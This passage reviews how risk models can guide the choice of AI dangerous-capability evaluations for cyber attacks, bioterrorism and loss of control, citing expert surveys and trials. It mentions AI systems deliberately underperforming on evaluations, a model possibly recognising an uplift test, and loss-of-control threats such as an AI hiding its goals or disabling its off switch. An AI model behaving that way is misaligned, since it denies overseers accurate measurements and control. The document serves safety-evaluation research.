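As the third section described, the human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The size of a disagreement doesn't show what kind of evidence would resolve it. The experts' arguments, which Murray and colleagues summarise, are more helpful here:

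| Risk factor | Why AI might increase it | Why it might not | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | New criminals could work without an established ransomware group | Getting started depends on money and reputation more than on technical skill | Data on who enters the market |
| Attempts per gang | AI could do the most time-consuming technical work | Gangs may hold back to avoid attention | A test of time saved, plus data on how gangs behave |
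| Moving to other machines | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error may set off alarms | A test in a network with realistic defences |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more valuable data and write more persuasive messages | Payment depends on company policy, and law enforcement has professional negotiators | An experiment on negotiation |

(The last column is an inference from the arguments, and the experts didn't discuss it.)

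The probability that a victim pays the ransom was one of those the experts disagreed on most. They weren't sure that an AI system good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion from the benchmark. The baseline estimate is that about 30% of victims pay, so in principle AI could more than triple that share. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so this is probably the study's clearest example of a missing test that could matter.

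By contrast, even an excellent test of hacking ability might not change anyone's estimate of the number of gangs. One argument from experts was that the ransomware group LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which no AI system can make unnecessary. If the real barrier is access to criminal networks, evaluators have to study criminals to measure it.

### Missing extremes in the simulated estimates

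As the assumed AI system became more capable, the human experts' estimates of total risk became more spread out, and extreme outcomes became relatively more likely. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such clear pattern. Relative to the typical spread of their estimates, extreme outcomes were least prominent for the AI of 2025, rather than for attacks without AI.

The two groups also disagreed about the size of the effect. In the ransomware scenario that both estimated, the human experts expected AI to increase the risk much more than the other group did, in some cases over ten times as much. A few very high values pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their distribution.

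This is a serious problem for choosing evaluations because SaferAI proposes looking for the factor whose uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk, and the simulated experts did worst at the upper end of the distribution. A ranking of uncertainties in the other eight scenarios is therefore less reliable than one based on the human estimates.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but think the results can still be useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to prioritise. Choosing a test is a comparison of this kind, and a bad choice does less harm than releasing a dangerous system. But comparing uncertainties requires ranges of the right width, which are harder to produce than a reasonable best guess.

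### Looking for the expensive steps

Evaluators can also choose tests by asking which parts of an attack cost the most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could make expensive parts of an attack cheap. They analysed over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and picked seven representative types of attack, which SaferAI later used as a starting point for its own scenarios.

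Rodriguez and colleagues then asked ten security experts at Google what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 or later. Each expert estimated the working days and expenses for every phase of two attacks, assuming that a typical Google security expert carried them out without AI. Two experts made estimates for each of seven attacks and could revise them after seeing each other's reasoning. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and a second commented on them.

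The researchers converted working days into money at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
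| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The final phase's average share of the cost depends a lot on one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the share falls from 18% to 11%.

These shares limit how much AI could save an attacker. If AI made weaponisation free, the same budget would pay for about 56% more attacks, compared with only 3% more if AI made installation free. An evaluator interested in attackers' costs can therefore put off testing installation, even if it is very uncertain whether AI can do it.

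Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 hacking challenges that test the skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private collection of a company called Pattern Labs, so AI systems were unlikely to have seen them in training. An early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium challenges and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The overall score is now only of historical interest, because AI has improved so much since, but the results for each skill illustrate how the method works:

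| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and identification | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model did best at avoiding detection, which Rodriguez and colleagues link mainly to installation and to command and control. These two stages together account for less than 10% of the cost of an average attack. Judged by cost, the model's lower score for developing malware was more worrying, because weaponisation is so expensive.

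Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that evaluators have focused on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence. They may be right, because an attacker who stays hidden is more likely to succeed, and the cost survey doesn't measure this. In SaferAI's models, cheaper attacks would mostly increase the number of attackers and attempts, while better evasion would increase the probability of success, so a search for expensive steps covers only part of the risk.

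It also doesn't account for uncertainty. If everyone already agrees that AI can carry out reconnaissance, another test of that ability will teach them little, even if reconnaissance makes up a fifth of the cost. The two approaches would work better together. The evaluator could first drop the steps where AI can't make much difference, then test the remaining step that experts are least sure about.

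One advantage of the cost survey is that the experts estimated something familiar. They knew the attacks and estimated how much work each phase would take people like their own colleagues. SaferAI's experts had to imagine how an AI system that solves a certain puzzle would help a criminal gang. The cost survey needed only 20 sets of estimates, but it doesn't cover the effect of AI, which has to be measured with tests.

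### Testing for one dangerous capability

An evaluator can also start from one especially harmful scenario. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of GovAI study data-damaging worms, which are malicious programs that spread from one computer to another by themselves. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of these attacks could have caused around $100 billion.

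According to the cyber-attack models, most attackers lack only an "elite exploit", a program that can take control of widely used software remotely without the victim doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked such exploits, which the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. This suggests that the attackers could manage everything except developing the exploit. Individual hackers also launched many worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were less secure, so a lack of willing attackers is probably not what prevents such attacks today.

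Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cyber security experts and forecasters with a strong record, with 17 to 21 people in each round. The respondents compared a near future in which AI stopped improving with one in which a study had found that AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. They assumed that anyone could download the AI system and use it without safeguards.

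With this capability, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a simple risk model based on attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage they could do, which put the increase at roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major worm alone. They conclude that there is an initial case for AI companies to evaluate for this capability and to consider mitigations if it appears.

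The model's numbers are only rough guides, because the survey was small and the evidence patchy. But its threshold is expressed as the result of an uplift study, so evaluators can test for it directly, without guessing what a score on a set of puzzles means for real hackers.

Such a study would be slow and might not give a clear answer. With 20 hackers, the AI-assisted group alone would need a total of five years of working time. If five of the 20 succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%, so the company would still not know whether the true rate was above the threshold. It would make sense to start with a cheaper test of whether the AI system can develop such an exploit with expert help, and to run the full study only if it can.

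The respondents broadly agreed on how large the risk was but disagreed about its parts, especially how willing states would be to launch a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. An uplift study could provide evidence about what mid-level attackers can do with AI, but no test of an AI system would show what a government is willing to do.

The respondents also disagreed about how much it would help to keep the model private with safeguards, or to give trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median respondents expected both precautions to reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted release, but some doubted that four months would be long enough. A company that doesn't know which precaution works will find it harder to act on a worrying test result, so it may need to study the precautions as well as the AI system.

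### When a benchmark stops being informative

SaferAI's estimates depend on two benchmarks, and AI systems have been improving at them quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in autumn 2025.

AI appears to have since moved well beyond the level SaferAI treated as state of the art. Halstead and Righetti write that the best AI systems were still weak at developing exploits during their survey, but that this changed dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median expert had expected AI to reach the survey's elite-exploit threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They haven't studied Mythos in depth, but find it hard to rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would reach the threshold. SaferAI's results for saturated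 benchmarks are therefore probably more relevant today than its results for the AI of 2025.

Saturation limits these models because the curve that links benchmark tasks to the experts' estimates ends at the hardest task the experts considered. Once a system reliably solves that task, further improvement doesn't change the model's risk estimate, even if the system's real hacking ability doubles.

The benchmark also becomes less useful as a test. If an evaluator is almost certain that a new system will solve every task, a perfect score won't change any decision. The human experts were most uncertain about what systems at this level would let criminals do, and the evaluator needs more realistic tests to reduce that uncertainty. Rodriguez and colleagues describe one option, the cyber range, a simulated network more elaborate than a single hacking puzzle. It can test whether a system can combine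 several steps of an attack, although the result depends on how closely the network and its defences resemble real ones.

Replacing the benchmark means asking the experts again, because their estimates refer to the old tasks. The choice of new benchmark also matters. In the human estimates, uplift rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or that the five tasks they chose from it may cover a wider range of difficulty. If BountyBench is more relevant, an evaluator would learn more about the risk from a new result on it than from one on Cybench.

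Using several benchmarks for each factor would make the model less dependent on any one of them, but the number of questions for experts would grow quickly. Five tasks from each of two benchmarks give 25 possible combinations of results. An expert who now gives 50 estimates per round for the ransomware model would have to give 250. Murray and colleagues propose asking only about the combinations most likely to affect the risk, or adding an intermediate quantity to the model, such as general hacking skill, that several benchmarks could measure together.

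## Which biological studies would most change the risk estimate?

A laboratory trial with the newest AI models would probably change the risk estimate more than any other study that AI evaluators can run. But the biggest uncertainty is how many people would try to start an epidemic, which no test of an AI system can measure.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much the risk would rise if a trial found that AI helps more people make a virus. His scenario involves one person, or a group of up to five, who makes and releases a virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model multiplies six factors:

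> yearly deaths = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory. Operational success is the chance that the same person would also manage it in the real world, where they have to obtain materials and avoid the police. Willingness is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. Righetti estimates these separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else who could afford the equipment. These are his estimates without AI, with 90% ranges in brackets:

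| Risk factor | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20m (10m–40m) | 200m (100m–400m) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Willingness, per million a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
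| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5m (0.1m–10m) | same | same |

(Righetti's summary table has slightly different values for laboratory and operational success, such as 33% instead of 26%.)

The estimated chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% per year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of this risk, although the other two groups outnumber them by more than a thousand to one.

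Righetti then supposes that a randomised trial finds that 11% of science graduates can make a virus within three months with AI, compared with 1% without it. He also supposes that AI helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The yearly probability then rises to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

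The laboratory trial would measure only part of this increase. The table below adds Righetti's assumptions one at a time, using his central values:

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Others' laboratory success rises to 1% | 0.56% |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40% | 0.68% |
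| Willingness doubles among graduates and others | 1.1% |

In this order, the trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement about what else would change if AI were this capable. He leaves operational success unchanged because he expects AI's help with planning to roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who get that far.

The web page for GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures from the full report, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and harm of about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion a year. It is unclear from either document which one is current. The full report is the better source because it was peer reviewed and its results follow from its inputs. The web page's probabilities match the median estimates of the model's reviewers, whose numbers may have been attributed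 to Righetti by mistake.

The reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions). Their median answers were 0.1% and 2,000 deaths without AI, and 0.6% and 8,000 deaths with it. This is only weak confirmation, because they had read Righetti's draft before answering. Their answers also varied so much that some people's 90% ranges didn't overlap.

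Righetti's figure of 2,000 deaths is the median of his simulation, so it need not match the nearly 4,000 deaths you get by multiplying the factors by hand (0.15% of 2.5 million). If the results are roughly lognormal, the average is about four times the median, and a decision based on expected harm should use the average.

### Uncertainty about attackers

Righetti doesn't run a formal sensitivity analysis, but he says that the wide ranges come mainly from uncertainty about the willingness of biology PhDs and about the most severe epidemics. A simple check agrees with him on willingness. The next table varies one factor at a time across its 90% range and keeps the others at their central values:

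| Factor | Yearly chance of an epidemic without AI | Could an AI evaluation measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness of biology PhDs | 0.05–1.2% | No |
| Willingness of science graduates | 0.13–0.43% | No |
| Number of biology PhDs with the means | 0.07–0.35% | No |
| Laboratory success of biology PhDs | 0.07–0.33% | Yes, in a trial |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 0.08–0.31% | Only partly |
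| Laboratory success of science graduates | 0.13–0.25% | Yes, in a trial |

The number of deaths per epidemic doesn't affect this probability, but it affects the estimate of total deaths as much as willingness does, because its high value is 100 times its low one. Righetti bases this number on natural epidemics. Most of the published averages he compares are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. AI evaluations can't resolve how much weight to give these rare disasters.

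Willingness is hard to study because the public record leaves out many foiled or abandoned plots. For example, the United States has had about one public case involving the poison ricin every three years, but some experts told Righetti that the true number of people who intend to use it is above ten a year. He expects willingness to be harder to estimate than the other factors, although government agencies with secret information may do better.

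An evaluation can provide a little indirect evidence about willingness. People are probably more likely to attempt an attack if they think it will work, so a large increase in laboratory success could also increase willingness. The two effects multiply. When Righetti raises graduates' laboratory success to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year, and when he raises their willingness to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. When he raises both, it exceeds 100,000.

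The 10% to 40% range for the chance of an epidemic may be too narrow. Experts in a survey that Righetti used fell into two camps on whether anyone already knows of a virus design that could cause an epidemic. He gave their answers little weight, partly because some of them had misunderstood the question. But if the disagreement is real, the range should be wider and this factor should rank higher. Righetti proposes a secure test in which experts use AI to look for such a design and a panel judges the result. The test would help estimate both this factor and the number of deaths, but it would be dangerous if run carelessly, and only a few institutions could run it.

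### Why written tests left the laboratory step open

Laboratory success is the factor AI developers have tried hardest to assess, mostly with written tests. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the biological evaluations of eight developers. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. AI systems had quickly overtaken human experts on most of the public question sets. One of the hardest, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers problems that come up in laboratory work. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22% on its questions from their own specialities.

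A bad score on a written test is more informative than a good one, as with the screening tests for cyber attacks. Sceptics argue that people learn laboratory work by doing it, and that they need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Written tests don't measure manual skill or access to a laboratory. Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, and note that many people already have access to a laboratory, but they think physical trials are the only way to answer the objections. They still supported Anthropic's May 2025 decision to strengthen the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because the company couldn't rule out a serious risk.

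Developers' own uplift studies have mostly been text-based too, and outsiders can't easily check them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic currently runs uplift trials with experts, and that the published results use small samples and lack confidence intervals. The measured uplift reached nearly twofold, then fell for Claude Opus 4.6. The drop could be noise, or the model may have recognised the test and performed worse. The paper concludes that no single biological evaluation can serve as the main key risk indicator.

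SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, defends written and computer-based tests against critics who want only laboratory studies. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks such tests above theoretical arguments but below laboratory trials, and ranks real incidents highest. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to rerun, while a large enough laboratory trial costs millions. Evaluators have to be sure they got the system's best performance before they use a low score to rule out a risk, because wrongly ruling out a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm.

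Written tests have a strong effect on experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters, which is also one of Righetti's sources. It asked about the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028:

| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
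|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on a written test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who took these forecasts literally would have had to multiply their risk estimate by five because of that test result.

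Strangely, a good test score raised the experts' estimate slightly more than evidence that half of all non-experts could do the laboratory work. The experts may have seen the score as a sign of much broader abilities, or the difference may be noise. Either way, choosing evaluations by how much they move experts' forecasts would be risky, because experts can react strongly to weak evidence.

### A trial with 153 novices

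In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran the first large physical trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the results. Righetti was a senior author.

The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

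| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, combined estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

AI didn't noticeably help people finish the core sequence. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks combined, which gave a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all with a typical task. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures.

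The statistical model that estimates an uplift of 1.42 per task puts the uplift for the sequence of three core tasks at only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying the per-task uplift across the three tasks would give almost 3, but someone who is good at one task is often good at the next, and AI may help with some tasks and not others.

Novices benefit far more from AI at a computer than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Findings from the laboratory trial may partly explain the difference. The models often suggested wrong materials for one task, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work, so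 they may have missed useful advice, although people who used AI more didn't do better at the cell-culture task.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey in which 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the trial's results. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected 12% of participants to complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it. The second figure was about five times too high. Risk models rely on similar judgements for factors that nobody can test, so this error is a reason to use wider ranges for those factors too.

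### What the trial changes in the model

The trial makes it less likely that mid-2025 AI has a very large effect on novices. In a simple calculation from the counts, the 95% interval for the change in completion rate has an upper limit of about a 7 percentage point gain, which is below the 10 points in Righetti's scenario.

If AI multiplied the laboratory success of graduates and others by 1.42 and changed nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic in his model would rise from 0.15% to 0.17%. Multipliers of 0.74 and 2.62, the ends of the interval, would give 0.14% and 0.21%. A 10-point gain for graduates alone would give 0.47%. These figures are rough because they use uplift on a typical task to approximate uplift for the whole process.

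This difference could change a decision even though willingness remains very uncertain. Suppose safeguards that remove nearly all the added risk would cost society $5 billion a year (an invented figure). Righetti estimates that the added harm would be between $10 billion and $1 trillion a year if AI met both thresholds in his scenario, so the safeguards would be worth buying even at the low end. With an uplift of 1.42, the added harm is only about $2 billion a year on the central estimates, and the safeguards look too expensive. A good trial can therefore have a high expected value of sample information (EVSI) even if it reduces total uncertainty much less than a study of willingness would.

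The trial's limitations don't all bias its results in the same direction. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, simplified some tasks and didn't require them to combine the steps into one process. These choices could make success look easier than it would be for a real attacker, so the 6.6% completion rate without AI shouldn't replace Righetti's 1%.

But the participants had only 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. Righetti's threshold allows three months, and he estimates that about 85% of successful graduates would be people willing to spend at least six months. A trial this short can't measure how much AI would help someone who keeps trying. Completion rates were also so low that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

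### Why newer models reopen the question

The participants used AI systems that are more than a year old, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that newer tools make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and that their result shouldn't be used as a worst-case estimate. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026. SecureBio says Active Site plans follow-up trials that will address other threats and some problems with the method.

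Until then, evaluators can use the first trial to design cheaper tests. SecureBio suggests going through the records to find where AI advice failed and checking whether newer models make the same mistakes. If scores on certain tasks predict success in the laboratory, evaluators could use them as "correlates of uplift", much as vaccine researchers use antibody levels to predict protection. One trial isn't enough to show that better scores go with more uplift, because that takes results from several models. A new model might also avoid every recorded mistake and still not help someone who lacks the manual skill for laboratory work.

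If newer models do much better on these tests, a second novice trial would be worth considering. It would need about 170 people in each group, more than twice as many as the first trial, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to 16.6%. Easier tasks or more time would raise completion rates but also change what the trial measures. Counting how far each participant gets is cheaper and uses more of the data, but the risk model would then need an estimate of how often partial progress leads to a finished virus.

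A trial with trained biologists might be just as informative. They account for most of the risk without AI in Righetti's model, and no trial has tested his assumption that AI would double their success rate. If their success rate did double, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%, even if nothing changed for the other groups. SecureBio also expects the first offenders to be people who could almost manage without AI. Trained people finish more often, so such a trial could detect the same relative improvement with fewer participants. It couldn't find a large relative improvement in people who already succeed most of the time, so the tasks would have to be hard enough that many participants fail without AI.

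## Can the ranking be trusted if the model is wrong?

The ranking can be only partly trusted, because a sensitivity analysis ranks only the inputs that the model contains and so leaves out any path to harm that nobody modelled. Suppose the bicycle owner models theft as a thief cutting the lock. However carefully the owner ranks the uncertainties in that model, the ranking won't include how often thieves leave the frame and take the wheels. Uncertainty about whether a model contains the right steps, paths and dependencies is called structural uncertainty.

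### Paths that nobody modelled

SaferAI's researchers set the "leak", the term for unlisted routes, to zero in their models. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the attack path in a model succeeds between 6% and 10% of the time, with every value in between equally likely. With no leak, that path accounts for all of the variance in the probability of success. Then suppose there is a one-in-five chance that attackers also have a route nobody thought of, which works 20% of the time. That possible route then accounts for about 98% of the variance.

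Even a rough range for the leak is therefore better than setting it to zero. Past incidents can help in estimating it. If five attack methods appear only once across 50 incident reports, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack uses an unseen method is 5/50, or 10%. This is probably too low if AI is changing how people attack.

In practice, a risk model is likely to miss some paths to harm. Ziosi and colleagues say that frameworks for anticipating misuse of advanced AI are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

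Some omissions affect every scenario. All of SaferAI's models treat evaluation results as accurate. But evaluators may fail to get the best performance out of a system, or the system may deliberately underperform. Either would make every model underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if included, would have more influence than any other parameter.

When an analyst adds up many scenarios, independent errors partly cancel but shared errors don't. Suppose each of nine equally large risk models has a variance of 4 from its own inputs and 1 from doubt about the tests, which all nine share. That doubt is 20% of the variance in each model. In the total, the independent variance is 9 × 4 = 36 and the shared variance is 9² × 1 = 81, so the doubt about the tests is 69% of the variance. An evaluator who looked at the models one at a time would miss this. Checking that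 the existing tests bring out a system's full ability may therefore be more useful than adding another test.

### When success attracts more attackers

A model can include every factor and still leave out a connection between two of them. Murray and colleagues don't link the number of attackers to the probability of success, although they note that more people would probably try if attacks worked more often.

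Suppose the risk depends on the number of attackers, which is uncertain by a factor of 30, and the probability of success, which is uncertain by a factor of 10. Experts estimated the number of attackers by assuming the usual success rate. If the two factors are independent, the attackers account for most of the variance on a logarithmic scale. If the number of attackers instead rises in proportion to the success rate, a doubling of the success rate quadruples the risk, and the order reverses:

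| Factor | Share if independent | Share if success attracts attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers at the usual success rate | 69% | 35% |
| Probability of success | 31% | 65% |

The 90% range of the risk also grows, from about 60-fold to about 300-fold. An analyst who assumed independence would study criminals, even though testing the AI system would be more informative. Counting the actual attackers would be more informative still, because their number would also be evidence about the success rate, but nobody can do that before the system is released.

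Defenders can have the opposite effect. If companies improve their security in response to successful attacks, and this cancels half of any rise on the logarithmic scale, the success probability accounts for only about 10% of the variance. So the case for another hacking test may depend on how criminals and companies react, which the model leaves out.

SaferAI's researchers say they could add such links with copulas, functions that control how strongly separate quantities move together. They haven't, because experts would have to estimate the extra parameters too, and bad estimates could do more harm than good. A simpler option is to ask experts one more question about the most important link, such as how many more gangs would attack if the success rate doubled.

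### Overconfident experts and rare disasters

If experts give ranges that are too narrow, the total will look too certain, but the ranking may not change. For example, if every true range is twice as wide as the stated one on a logarithmic scale, each factor keeps its share of the variance.

The ranking fails when experts are more overconfident about some factors than others. If they give a tenfold range for one factor and a sixfold range for another, the first accounts for 62% of the variance. But if the first range is right and the second should be twice as wide on the logarithmic scale (36-fold), the second factor accounts for 71%. The ranking may therefore place the factor that most needs testing too low because experts overestimate how well they understand it.

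Evaluators can't easily know in advance where this has happened. For example, the forecasters in the previous section predicted about five times too many successes among novices with AI. Evaluators could include a few questions with known answers in every elicitation and check how often the truth falls inside each expert's range. This would at least identify experts whose ranges are usually too narrow, although an expert who is well calibrated about past break-ins may still be badly calibrated about future AI.

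Rare disasters cause a different problem. Say an attack normally costs $1m, but one in 1,000 costs $10 billion. The average is about $11m, and more than 90% of it comes from the rare case. A record of 500 attacks has a 61% chance of not including any of these rare cases. An analyst with a record without one would probably conclude that the damage per attack is well known and not worth studying. If the chance of a rare case could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the average damage could be from $2m to about $100m.

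SaferAI's experts estimate an average and give a range around it, so they have to factor the worst cases into that average in their heads. This is easy to get wrong, especially for the simulated experts, which handled extreme outcomes poorly.

### Asking for the total directly

In 2026, SaferAI's cyber models prompted an online debate about whether such models are worth building. One critic suggested describing the AI system and everything it can do to experts, then asking them to estimate the yearly harm. The critic expected this to be more accurate than multiplying estimates for separate steps, especially when experts know much more about a system than its benchmark scores.

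The critic's main reason was that a few big considerations may matter more than precise estimates of each step. Attackers may put in more effort when attacks become profitable. Companies and governments may step in if losses get very high. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, but finding more than they can fix in time may also help attackers. An expert who estimates the total can take all of these into account, even if the designers of a fixed formula left them out.

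SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed more readily on the answers. The critic thought this agreement was a bad sign, because experts who agree on every step but not on the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement.

SaferAI answered that experts may be imagining different scenarios. This happens even with narrow questions, and a question about total harm leaves much more room for it. But the researchers admitted that different interpretations might be useful, because averaging them covers more possibilities, and that they hadn't tested this.

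For evidence, they pointed to *Uncertain Judgments*, a standard textbook on elicitation, which cites three studies from between 1988 and 1996 in favour of breaking questions down. They acknowledged that these studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. Even if people do estimate parts better than wholes, the gain can disappear when an analyst multiplies the parts together. If each of k factors has a typical error of size s on the logarithmic scale, the error of the product is

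> s × √k if the errors are independent
>
> s × k if they all go in the same direction

With four factors, each estimated to within a factor of 3, the product is accurate to within about a factor of 9 if the errors are independent and a factor of 81 if they all run in the same direction. A direct estimate accurate to within a factor of 10 would be about as good as the first and much better than the second. Both figures hold only if the formula itself is right.

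The critic may well be right about accuracy, but a single number for total harm doesn't help anyone choose a test. SaferAI's researchers made this point too. They want to know where the risk comes from, and an explicit structure lets people see exactly what they disagree about. The critic objected only to deriving the total mechanically from narrow estimates, not to experts building models to explain their answers.

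Direct estimates can also hide disagreement. Respondents in Halstead and Righetti's worm survey had similar totals but disagreed about parts of the risk that a study could help clarify.

### Loss of control

All these problems are worse for loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. There are no past catastrophes of this kind to provide data, and people disagree about how one would happen. Murray and colleagues also point out that there is no baseline without AI, so an analyst can't start from crime statistics and estimate the uplift from AI.

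A preprint from June 2026 tries to quantify this risk anyway, up to the year 2070. It uses a bowtie diagram, which has the event to be avoided in the middle, threats that could cause it on the left and possible consequences on the right. Barriers on both sides could stop each path. The six threats include an AI system that improves itself rapidly, one that hides its real goals, and one that disables its off switch. The probability of losing control is the sum over the six threats:

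> P(loss of control) = Σ (starting probability × probability that every barrier fails)

For example, a threat with a starting probability of 20% and three barriers that each fail half the time would add 2.5%. The preprint takes its inputs from published expert opinion, mostly 5% to 30% for the threats and 30% to 80% for the chance that each preventive barrier fails. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

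That range is far too narrow for such a disputed question. One of the expert surveys cited in the preprint has a range of 10% to 80%. The preprint's range is narrow largely because every input is drawn independently, so high values for some threats cancel low values for others. If six equal threats are each uncertain by 40%, their sum is uncertain by only about 16%. But someone who is too optimistic about one threat is probably too optimistic about the others. In the preprint, moving all six starting probabilities to their lowest or highest values together gives 8.2% or 17.9%, well outside the 90% range.

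The preprint also ranks groups of inputs by how much they affect the result:

| Inputs changed together | Number of inputs | Change in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probabilities of the threats | 6 | 36–40% |
| Techniques for aligning AI with human goals | 3 | about 10.5% |
| International governance | 2 | 5–6% |
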